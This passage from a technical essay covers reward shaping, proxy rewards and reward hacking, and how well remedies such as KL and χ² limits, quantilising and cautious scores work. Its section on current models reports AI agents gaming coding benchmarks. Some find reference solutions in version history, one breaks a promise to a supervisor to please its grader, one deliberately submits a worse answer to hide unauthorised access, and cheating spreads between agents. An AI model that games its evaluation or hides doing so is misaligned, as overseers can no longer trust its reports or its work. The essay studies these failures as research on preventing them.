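Marklund and colleagues prove severe harm only for the three-state example, and they concede that in real settings a learned reward is unlikely to fit their definition exactly. The two conditions are therefore a reason to examine an environment closely, but not a proven test. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy later studied misspecified rewards of any kind in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026). They proved that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent does catastrophic harm by pursuing such rewards.

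### Paying for progress without changing the goal

Designers often have good reason to reward intermediate steps, because an agent that starts by acting at random may never find a reward given only at the end of a long task. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, uses the example of a bicycle that has to reach a goal to show how such rewards can go wrong. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. To speed up learning, the designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward now gives 2 and a move back still gives −1, so the bicycle can go forward and back forever, gaining 1 each time. Similarly, Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated bicycle rode in circles around its starting point in 1998.

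Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to pay for progress that avoids the problem. The designer gives each state a *potential* Φ(s), a rough measure of how promising it is, and adds to the reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If the potential in the bicycle example, which has no discounting, rises by 3 with each position, a move forward still earns a reward of 2, but a move back now earns −4. Together the two moves earn −2, as they did before the designer added anything.

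The method preserves the best policy because the additions cancel along a trajectory:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential except the first is added once and subtracted once, so all policies that start in s₀ gain or lose the same amount. By the same argument, Q⋆(s, a) at any later state s changes by −Φ(s) for every action a, so the ranking of actions stays the same.

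*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that even an inaccurate potential leaves the best policies unchanged. If the task can end, however, the potential has to be 0 in every final state. Otherwise the last term does not cancel, and the agent may choose an ending because of its potential. Ng and colleagues also show that no other kind of bonus for transitions leaves the best policies unchanged in every environment, though others can do so in particular ones.

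Shaping removes the trap in the three-state example. When the agent maximizes average reward instead of discounted return, F is Φ(s′) − Φ(s). Let Φ be V⋆, the function that caused the trap when it was used as a reward. F then adds 16.76 on entering the middle state, nothing for staying there, 2.12 on reaching the goal, and −18.88 on returning to the common state. These amounts sum to 0 over each cycle, so always moving still averages 1.12 and staying in the middle still averages −1. *Temporal-Logic-Based Reward Shaping for Continuing Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020) proves a related result for average rewards, that a designer can recover the original best policy whatever potential the agent trained with.

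The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not whether the agent finds it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) cites experiments in which adding a constant to the potential changed how well neural networks learned, although in theory it should make no difference. Bahrpeyma also restricts the guarantee to bonuses that a designer adds to a known reward. The guarantee doesn't help with a learned score that already mixes means and ends, because there is no separate true reward to preserve.

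Mannion, Devlin and Mason (2017), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study shaping for agents with several values, whose rewards are lists of numbers. If the agent adds its values up with fixed weights, the designer can shape each one separately, because a weighted sum of potentials is another potential. If the agent uses a nonlinear rule, shaping can change which policy it selects. Suppose three policies have returns for power and benevolence of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4), and the agent selects the policy whose smaller return is highest, which is (4, 4). If the potential for power is −10 in the starting state, shaping adds 10 to every power return. The returns become (20, 0), (10, 10) and (14, 4), and the agent selects the second policy. Setting every potential to 0 in the starting state prevents this.

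### Using the advantage function as a reward

Shaping with Φ = V⋆ has a remarkable consequence. On average, the reward plus the shaping bonus comes to

A⋆(s, a) = Q⋆(s, a) − V⋆(s)

The *optimal advantage function* measures how much worse an action is than the best one available in the same state. It is 0 for the best action and negative for the others. For Sam, partying when healthy and relaxing when sick both have an advantage of 0. Relaxing when healthy has an advantage of about −0.6, and partying when sick about −1.8. If these advantages were the rewards, the highest possible return would be 0, and Sam could reach it only by following the original best policy.

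Like V⋆, the advantage depends on what happens later, but being in a promising state does not by itself raise it. In the three-state example, staying in the middle has an expected return of 16.76 but an advantage of −2.12.

In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) argue that this explains why learning from comparisons often works. In one of their examples, every step has a reward of −1, so two clips of two steps each have the same total reward. Most people would presumably still prefer the clip that follows the best route to the one that wastes its moves. If people judge clips by how far they depart from the best decisions, the standard algorithm learns an approximation of A⋆ while its designers think they have learned a reward.

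Whether the same kind of foresight leads to V⋆ or to A⋆ depends partly on whether the learned score can apply to moves or only to states. In a deterministic environment, bootstrapped return and advantage give the same ranking to two clips that start in the same state. Marklund and colleagues' algorithm scores states, so it has to credit the state that a good move leads to, whereas Knox and colleagues' algorithm can credit the move itself.

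The exact advantage function is a safe reward, but an approximation may not be. If a learned score is slightly too high, a loop of states may have a positive total, and the agent then gains by circling forever instead of finishing the task. If every loop has a negative total, the agent hurries to finish, even when it should continue. Knox and colleagues trained on simulated preferences in 90 small grid worlds, with 1,080 runs. They compared an agent that used the learned advantage as a reward with one that took the action with the highest learned advantage. The two performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better.

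Marklund and colleagues cite this study as showing that agents do poorly with approximations, but Knox and colleagues themselves found that the mistake was "not ruinous" on average, especially when the training clips included what happens after a task ends, with a reward of 0. Including this brought the best action's learned advantage closer to 0 in each state but did not remove the bias for or against finishing, so they recommend choosing the action with the highest advantage directly. That avoids the loops, but a learned advantage function applies to only one environment. If a road closes, a driver needs a new advantage function but can keep the old reward.

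### Separating goals from beliefs

Another reply is to change the model of how people choose. Marklund and Van Roy fit two functions to the comparisons at once, a reward r for what happens inside a clip and a function V for what the person expects afterwards. The agent then keeps r and discards V. Marklund and Van Roy prove that r matches the person's goals if some reward function can express the person's preferences and the person compares clips by imagining how each would continue. The person must use the same beliefs about the future for every clip, but those beliefs can be false.

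A test of the method used a five-by-five grid and two simulated people, who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner. One wrongly believed the robot could leave the grid on one side and reappear on the other, and so thought every corner was close to the goal. The two made different choices, but the algorithm recovered the same reward from both. It needed about 15,000 comparisons, or about 600 for each of the 25 states, to bring the typical error down to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

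The table shows whether each kind of learner would, with unlimited data, learn a reward that matches the person's goals. The rows about advantage assume that the agent knows how the environment works.

| What people's choices depend on | Learner assumes rewards inside the clip | Learner assumes advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards inside the clip | Yes | No | Yes |
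| Advantage, with true beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Advantage, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The new model is at least as reliable as the others in every row. It still fails when people judge decisions by their advantage and are wrong about the consequences, which must be common.

Asking people to compare clips that end in the same state can achieve much of the same effect, because whatever they expect afterwards is the same for both clips and cancels out. In the three-state example, one clip might go common, common, middle and the other common, middle, middle. Only the true difference of 1 between the common and middle states remains. The model predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time, and even the standard algorithm would learn that the middle state has a negative reward. In Marklund and Van Roy's experiment, such pairs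 sped up learning, most of all when people's expectations strongly influenced their choices.

De Font-Reaulx proposes that agents also represent why a person values something. The value of an outcome is then its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to the chances of other outcomes the person cares about. An agent that represented Miriam's values this way could infer that she would not want a vaccine that did nothing. The model leaves open the hard question of whether an agent should serve the wish a person has or the one they would have if they knew better, as when someone values smoking only because they believe it is harmless.

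### Power as a means

It is easy to reward power as an end when people want it as a means. Some people want control for its own sake, but many want control of a budget for what they can do with the money.

The three states can describe such a budget. An agent usually runs a group's daily business, which scores 0. Occasionally it gains control of the group's savings, and the group loses 1 for each step the agent holds the money. The agent can then spend the savings on a clinic worth 20 and wait for the next opportunity. A designer who notices that every clinic begins with control of the savings might add a score for power. If this score is more than 2.25 per step, the total score for holding the money exceeds 1.25 per step, and the agent never builds a clinic.

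The score would be correct if the members valued control that highly for its own sake. To find out, the designer could show them two clips that both end with the agent in control of the savings, but in one the agent takes control a step earlier. Members who value control in itself should prefer the earlier takeover, while those who only want the clinic should prefer the later one. Clips with different endings would not distinguish the two groups, since both prefer the clip that brings the clinic closer.

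Using a formal measure of power as the reward does not solve this problem. Turner and colleagues' POWER is an average of expected returns over many possible goals, so an agent that receives it as a reward is rewarded for its prospects. Suppose that the agent in the earlier budget example can postpone its choice between seizing the money and sharing it. With uniformly distributed rewards, its POWER is 0.75 while it is undecided and 0.5 once it has chosen. If it receives POWER as its reward at every step, it will postpone the choice forever.

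Where power is only a means, the designer can make it a potential instead of a score. The agent then gains reward when it takes control of the savings and loses the same amount when it spends them, so it gains nothing by hoarding. But a potential doesn't change which policy is best, so if members also want some control for its own sake, the designer needs to include that part of its value in R_v, set low enough that the agent still builds the clinic.

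## What happens when an agent maximises an imperfect score

A score can be wrong for reasons other than confusing means with ends. A designer may leave out a feature, an annotator may misread a scene, or a neural network may give an inaccurate score to a state unlike any in its training data. Such errors do little harm when people use the score to describe ordinary behaviour. They matter more when an agent searches for high scores, because the search favours states whose scores are too high.

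### One wrong state

Suppose the designer of a hospital robot scores its benevolence by counting the patient calls it clears. Occasionally a call button sticks. The robot can then clear the same call twice per step, while the patient can't ask for anything.

| State | True benevolence | Proxy score | Share of steps in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping a patient | 1 | 1 | 60% |
| Waiting | 0 | 0 | 39.9% |
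| At a stuck button | −2 | 2 | 0.1% |

In ordinary use, the proxy averages 0.602 per step and true benevolence averages 0.598, with a correlation of 0.97. A designer who checked 1,000 random steps would have a 37% chance of finding no error.

A robot that maximises the proxy looks for a stuck button and stays there, earning an average proxy reward of 2 per step while the true reward averages −2. Stuck buttons being rare does little to prevent this. With γ = 0.9, helping patients from now on returns 10 and staying at a stuck button returns 20, so the robot would give up six steps of useful work to reach one (0.9⁶ × 20 = 10.6).

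*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures misalignment as the average size of the score's error over the states a policy visits. By that measure, the robot's misalignment rises from 0.004 in ordinary use to 4, although the score hasn't changed.

Errors that average to zero cause the same problem. If 100 states are equally good and each score is off by a random amount of up to 0.5 in either direction, the highest score is too high by 0.49 on average.

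Learned scores contain many errors for an agent to find. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight reward models, which are networks trained to score language models' answers. Each test paired a good answer with one altered to exploit weaknesses in scoring. On average, individual models scored the good answer higher between 67.5% and 84.1% of the time. One model did so only 21% of the time when the alteration was to remove hedges.

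### Hackable pairs

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when raising a proxy could lower the true reward. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected returns of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable* if there are two policies for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where cleaning each room has a true value of 1. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, the true reward and the proxy form a hackable pair, because cleaning the attic alone gets a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable as long as the robot doesn't choose rooms at random. Some policies with different true values then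 get the same proxy score, but a worse policy never scores higher than a better one.

This safety no longer holds if the agent can choose at random. A policy that cleans the attic with probability 0.9 returns 0.9 under both the proxy and the true reward. A policy that cleans only the kitchen returns 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite order.

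Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite MDP. If the agent may use any policy, including random ones, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if both rank all policies identically or one gives every policy the same return. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. Unless one of these conditions holds, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. Restricting the agent to policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy doesn't prevent this, because small changes are still possible. But if the agent must choose from a finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, there is always an unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward and doesn't give every policy the same return.

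A score for one value is therefore almost always hackable with respect to a person's whole value system. Skalse and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about rewards for narrow tasks, but they call their definition arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even in cases where excellent behaviour gets a low proxy score. An agent learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a solution to climate change that its reward undervalues, so a hackable proxy may never cause trouble in practice.

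Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give a definition closer to what a designer would worry about. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the states and actions this policy produces. The proxy is hackable if maximising it yields a lower true return than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this as less strict than the earlier definition.

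The call-button score is hackable by either definition, and so is average speed as a proxy for short commutes. In a traffic simulation by Laidlaw and colleagues, self-driving cars raised the average speed by blocking the on-ramps. Highway traffic then moved freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

### How far an agent can safely optimise

Optimising a proxy often helps at first. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained agents on proxies at varying distances from the true reward. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. This frequency depends on how they generated the environments and rewards, so it doesn't predict how often a designer's proxy would fail.

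Their geometric explanation is that early training raises both the proxy and true rewards as long as the two point in broadly similar directions. Eventually the agent reaches a boundary of what the environment allows, such as spending all its time on one activity. It can then raise the proxy further only by moving along the boundary, which may lower the true return.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, for a broad class of methods with a single setting for how hard they optimise, the true reward changes direction at most once as that setting increases. A designer who can occasionally measure the true reward could therefore increase the setting until the true reward begins to fall.

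Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound that requires no such measurements if the designer knows the correlation r. For a policy π and a base policy π₀,

[J(π) − J(π₀)]/σ ≥ (1/r) ( [J̃(π) − J̃(π₀)]/σ̃ − √((1 − r²) χ²) )

where J and J̃ are the true and proxy returns per step, and σ and σ̃ are the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. χ² measures how much more often π visits certain states and actions than π₀ does.

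In this example, the hospital robot's base policy is ordinary use. For a robot that always helps, χ² is 1/0.6 − 1 = 0.67, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.31 per step, compared with an actual gain of 0.40. For a robot that stays at a stuck button, χ² is 1/0.001 − 1 = 999, and the bound allows a loss of 2.65, close to the actual loss of 2.60.

The robot can maximise the proxy minus a penalty based on √χ². If it can divide its time freely, the penalty from the bound leads it to spend about 0.8% of its steps at stuck buttons, eight times the share in ordinary use. Its true average is still 0.97, because it spends nearly all its other steps helping.

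Marklund and colleagues ask how much information a proxy needs before an extremely capable agent can maximise it safely. Suppose true scores run from −1 to 1, any average below 0.5 is a catastrophe, and an agent maximising an arbitrary score reliably ends up at 0.01. If even a capable agent has at most a one-in-a-million chance of bringing about any particular outcome, their theorem requires the proxy to contain at least 2.3 million bits about the true reward. That would fit in a small file, but for an agent that runs a company's software, they expect the requirement to reach millions or billions of terabytes.

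The basic theorem assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. Scores built from features violate this assumption, since one judgement about fuel applies to every route. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes and argue that the requirement would remain enormous, but this conclusion depends on how well the groups match what people care about. More hopefully, they also prove that, under a mild condition, however little information the designer can supply, an agent with some proxy and some limit on optimisation does better than one that knows nothing.

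### Gaming the score or changing it

A robot that stays at a stuck button games its score by exploiting an existing error, while one that writes false calls into the log tampers with the process that computes the score. Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking and consider the boundary between gaming and tampering imprecise. If the state records the condition of the log, the designer can assign a low score to falsifying the log, as with any other bad action. This works only while the robot cannot alter that record too.

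Better measurement may help less when an agent tampers with the evaluation. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) contrasts a "Goodhart regime", in which an agent shifts its effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation measures, with a "Campbell regime", in which it degrades the evaluation. The paper conjectures, without proof, that a capable agent in the Campbell regime could degrade the evaluation faster than people improve it.

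### Do trained agents pursue reward?

Alex Turner, who also led the work on POWER, argued in 2022 that reward is not a trained agent's optimisation target. In the training methods Turner had in mind, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, training strengthens its tendency to recognise and collect rubbish. Suppose the robot later learns that pressing a button also produces reward. Its training has not reinforced pressing the button, and doing so could change the robot so that it collects less rubbish.

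Turner argues that training selects for anything that always accompanies reward, such as a clean floor, just as strongly as it selects for high reward. This is a reply to the objection that training must produce agents that want reward because it selects agents for high reward.

The forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* summarises a reply by the essayist Gwern, who holds that reward is the target for many kinds of algorithms. The clearest case is planning agents, which search for actions with high predicted reward. People disagree about this partly because they use "agent" for both the training algorithm and the policy it produces. *Two notions of a goal* points out that an agent whose training has ended only chooses actions, while one that keeps learning, as people do, also keeps adjusting what it aims for.

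Turner's argument is weaker for language models because they are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Reinforcement learning can therefore strengthen reasoning about reward from the start, as Turner has since acknowledged.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models follow the grader, the automated process that scores their work. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

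They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during a training run without safety training:

| Model version | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behaviour depended strongly on what it believed the grader wanted, even when this conflicted with its developer's wishes. This is good evidence against the view that reward only shapes a model's habits. But the model might satisfy the grader either because it wants reward for its own sake or because doing so protects some other goal, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

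An agent that plans over explicit value scores maximises them by construction, so the hospital robot will go to the stuck button whatever its training history. Whether it tampers with its scores depends on how the planner evaluates the future. Suppose the robot could rewrite its score function so that every state scores 100, then stand idle. With γ = 0.9, a planner that evaluates this future with its present scores gives it a return of 0, compared with 10 for helping. A planner that uses the scores it predicts the rewritten function will produce gives it a return of up to 1,000. The designer can avoid the incentive to tamper by making the planner use its present scores, but those scores must still be correct for stuck buttons.

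Turner's argument applies to an agent that receives value scores only as training rewards. Even if the benevolence score is perfect, the agent might learn to pursue something else that accompanied benevolence during training.

### Score gaming by current models

This behaviour is clear in coding tests because a program can pass a test without doing what the test was meant to check. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, audited 3,810 runs in which AI agents had passed benchmark tasks. They counted a violation only with evidence that the agent had deliberately used an illegitimate method relevant to its grade. A common violation was finding the reference solution in the project's version history.

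The table gives results for one benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. It lists each company's models in order of release, and the rates cover only tasks that every model in a given comparison passed.

| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

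Gaming increased with capability for a while, but fell in the latest models in the audit. Fable 5.1's rate fell partly because it failed some tasks that Fable 5 had passed by cheating, but the rate also fell from 67% to 11% on the 36 tasks that both models passed. The researchers did not standardise access to networks and version histories, so the rates may reflect differences in access as well as the models' own tendencies.

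Reinforcement learning may encourage models to game their scores. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The survey considers this comparison only suggestive because it covers one model family. Some models also conceal their gaming. Højmark and colleagues report that a Claude Mythos model got unauthorised access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

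Whether an agent games its score also depends on what it sees other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents received programming problems with one faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule in their instructions. Working alone, 7% of agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

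Even without an example to copy, single agents cheated more when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted (30 in 68, compared with 4 in 68 otherwise). Rejecting cheats did not fully undo their influence. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on a new problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%). The difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only written notes. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat. Every task was a programming problem, so the results may not carry over to other scores. But they show that testing an agent alone can greatly underestimate how often it will game a score in a group.

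### Remedies and their measured effects

The best-measured remedy is to limit how far optimisation moves the agent from a base policy. Language model developers usually penalise changes in action probabilities, measured by KL divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues compared this with a χ² penalty on changes in how often the agent visits states and takes actions. The table gives the true reward (higher is better), with traffic and glucose figures in thousands.

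| Task | Base policy | Proxy, no limit | KL limit on action probabilities | χ² limit on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model answers | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | Not tested |

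Both limits prevented the collapse, but only the χ² limit clearly improved on the base policy for glucose control. Slightly smaller insulin doses are a small change in the agent's actions, but over time they can move a patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. In the pandemic task, even the better limit missed most of the possible improvement. Both methods would also probably do worse in practice, because the researchers report results for the limit strengths that scored best on the true reward, which a designer would not normally know.

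Stopping training early is safer but can give up much of the reward. Karwowski and colleagues stop when further training might lower some reward within a given distance of the proxy. Their method prevented a fall in true return in every experiment, but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It also requires a correct upper limit on how far the proxy is from the true reward.

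A designer might instead replace maximisation with a threshold. Asking the hospital robot for an average score of at least 0.9 does not solve its problem, because staying at a stuck button also meets that threshold. *Quantilising* adds a base policy, and the agent picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of what that policy would do. *MONA* (2025) describes this as aiming to do "fairly well". If the hospital robot picks from the top 10% of its ordinary steps, 1% of its choices are stuck buttons and its true average is 0.97. If it picks from the top 0.1%, all of its choices are stuck buttons and its true average is −2. These figures come from the invented example and do not show how well the method works in practice.

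Another approach is to lower a score when it is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score from a range of possible rewards r:

r_cautious = −β log E[e^(−r/β)]

Suppose five networks score a stuck button, four giving 2 and one giving −2. Their mean is 1.2, which is higher than the score of 1 for helping patients. With β = 1 the cautious score is −0.46, so the robot helps patients. With β = 10 it is 1.06, so the robot goes to the stuck button. As β approaches 0, the cautious score approaches the lowest of the five scores. If all five networks make the same mistake, no choice of β corrects it.

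Support for caution is mixed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that cautious selection beats choosing the highest-scoring of several answers, but in a deliberately simplified setting. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) finds that keeping a model closer to its starting policy in one phase of training can increase reward hacking when the model later learns from new answers.

Warnings can limit the spread of cheating between agents. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, warnings from honest agents kept cheating at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Warnings worked less well once the record had accepted a cheat, when 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

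Designers can also remove the opportunity to game the score. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) describes an optimiser that rewrote a model's instructions to raise a faulty score. The new instructions included passages describing the gaming strategy. Deleting those passages reduced gaming and raised the true reward, but in the main experiments the researchers told the model that deleted them which strategy to look for.

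Luo and colleagues repaired benchmark tasks in three case studies. Blocking the route an agent had used could leave the same information available by another route, so they ran new agents on each repaired task and audited the passes. After the final repairs, no agent they tested reached the protected information, and every pass was legitimate.

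## What a reward number leaves out of a value

Even an accurate score can have the wrong form. An agent that uses a value as a reward needs a number for each state or action, and it judges a course of action by adding up those numbers. This method already failed for the coordinator who had to divide two tasks fairly without a record of who took the first one. Other values may not fit this form either, whatever numbers the designer picks.

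### The reward hypothesis

The *reward hypothesis* is Sutton and Barto's claim that maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. Whether it is true depends on what counts as a goal. If a goal is one fixed policy, the hypothesis is trivially true, as Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. The designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what that policy would do, and −1 otherwise. But a designer who can write this reward already knows the right action in every state.

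Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, take a goal to be a ranking of trajectories. The ranking also covers lotteries, which lead to different trajectories with certain probabilities. They prove that a reward for single steps can reproduce the ranking if and only if it meets five conditions:

- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
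- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change their order.
- **Continuity:** if B ranks between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two trajectories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ, which depends only on that step.

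Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. Together they guarantee a utility u for every trajectory. An agent could then treat the rise in utility at each step as its reward, but to calculate the rise it might have to remember everything that had happened. Temporal γ-indifference removes the need for memory, because it implies

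u(step, then the rest) = r(step) + γ(step) u(the rest)

This has the form of the Bellman equation, except that the discount can vary from step to step. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example of seemingly reasonable preferences that no single fixed discount can reproduce. The preferences are about walking along a cliff on a high, middle or low path.

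The theorem does not establish whether human values meet the five conditions. People's choices often violate them, but Bowling and colleagues reply that a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly.

### Why an agent needs more than a ranking

Ranking outcomes instead of assigning them numbers works only when the agent doesn't have to choose under uncertainty. Suppose a hospital robot can take medicine to a patient by a slow route, which always takes ten minutes, or by a shortcut. The shortcut gets the medicine there at once 90% of the time, but otherwise the robot gets stuck and the patient receives nothing. Everyone agrees that immediate delivery is best and no delivery is worst, but the robot can't choose a route from that ranking alone.

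To find out, the designer could ask the doctors how reliable the shortcut would have to be for the two routes to be equally good. If immediate delivery scores 1 and no delivery scores 0, an answer of 98% means that delivery in ten minutes scores 0.98. The shortcut is worth only 0.9, so the robot takes the slow route. If the doctors answer 70%, delivery in ten minutes scores 0.7 and the robot takes the shortcut.

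Choices between lotteries can also show that two differences in value are equal. Bowling and colleagues explain that A is better than B by the same amount as C is better than D if a coin toss between A and D is exactly as good as one between B and C. The designer can make sense of this without believing in units of benevolence.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to words. A reward of 7 has meaning only through the preferences that the whole reward function represents. Different numbers can represent the same preferences, just as different sentences can describe the same event. An objection to representing benevolence with rewards therefore has to show that people's preferences, or the reasons behind them, lack the structure that a reward requires. It is not enough to point out that benevolence is not a quantity like length.

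### A task that no reward on current states can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) looked for tasks that no *Markov reward* can express. A Markov reward depends only on the current step. In an example from a summary by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2021), a robot has to go all the way round a grid with an obstacle in the middle, either clockwise or counterclockwise.

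Suppose some reward makes both laps optimal. A policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal from every cell it reaches, so both directions are optimal in every cell. The robot could then go clockwise in one cell and counterclockwise in the next. It would step back and forth between the two forever and still get the highest possible return.

Giving one lap a slightly higher return than the other does not help. A robot on the lower-return lap could then change its action in a single cell and follow a policy that completes neither lap but has a higher return than one of the two acceptable policies.

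Equal treatment can have the same structure. Suppose a robot serves two wards, and on each it can see either the sickest patient first or the one who has waited longest. Either rule is acceptable if both wards get the same one. As with the coordinator's two tasks, the expected rewards of the two equal policies add up to the same total as those of the two unequal ones, so no reward function can rank both equal policies above both unequal ones.

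Abel and colleagues also found an efficient test that either produces a suitable reward for a finite environment or shows that none exists. They applied it to random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random, these results don't indicate how often human values would have no suitable reward.

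They also show that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of two environments, but no single reward that works in both. Schwartz describes values as standards that apply across situations, but a designer may have to express the same standard with different rewards in different environments.

### Keeping a promise

Suppose a robot can bring a patient water or tidy the ward, and the two are equally good unless the robot has promised the water, in which case bringing it is better. This violates temporal γ-indifference, which requires that adding the same earlier event to both options multiplies the strength of the preference between them by γ. Without the promise, that strength is 0, so it should still be 0 after the promise is added, whatever the value of γ.

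The designer could let the reward depend on the whole sequence of states, as *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) does. But with only 20 states, there are about ten trillion sequences of ten states. A *reward machine* stores only the part of the history that affects the reward. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes it as a small automaton that changes state when certain events occur. For the promise, it could work like this:

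| Memory before | Event | Memory after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | Robot promises water | Promise open | 0 |
| Promise open | Robot brings water | No promise | 0 |
| Promise open | Deadline passes | No promise | −1 |

If the agent's state includes this memory, the reward is Markov again and value iteration works as before. For the lap, the robot would need to remember which way it was going.

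Memory makes the state space larger. If a promise can be due up to five steps away, the memory needs six values, one for no promise and one for each number of steps left, so the 20 states become 120. With ten patients, each of whom may hold a separate promise, the 20 states become about 1.2 billion.

The designer still has to choose the rewards well. If keeping a promise scored 1 instead of 0, the robot could gain reward by making unnecessary promises and keeping them. With the rewards in the table, a robot that never promises anything scores as well as one that keeps every promise. That is acceptable if the designer only wants to avoid broken promises, but not if the designer also wants the robot to be reliable when asked.

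Some histories are harder to compress. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) studies fairness measures that depend on how people have fared so far. It proves that added memory can make only one class of these measures Markov. An exact tally with no upper limit, for example, needs a growing number of memory values.

Agents that learn what to remember can also lose information they need. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) describes a task in which an agent must visit two zones without ever touching lava. Two agents can end up with the same position and the same compressed memory even though only one of them touched the lava. A robot that had lost track of its promise in this way could not tell that tidying the ward was now wrong. A memory that keeps the right information can avoid this loss. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) proves that policies based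 only on the current state and a stored promise can have the same value as the corresponding policies based on the full history.

### Values that look ahead by different amounts

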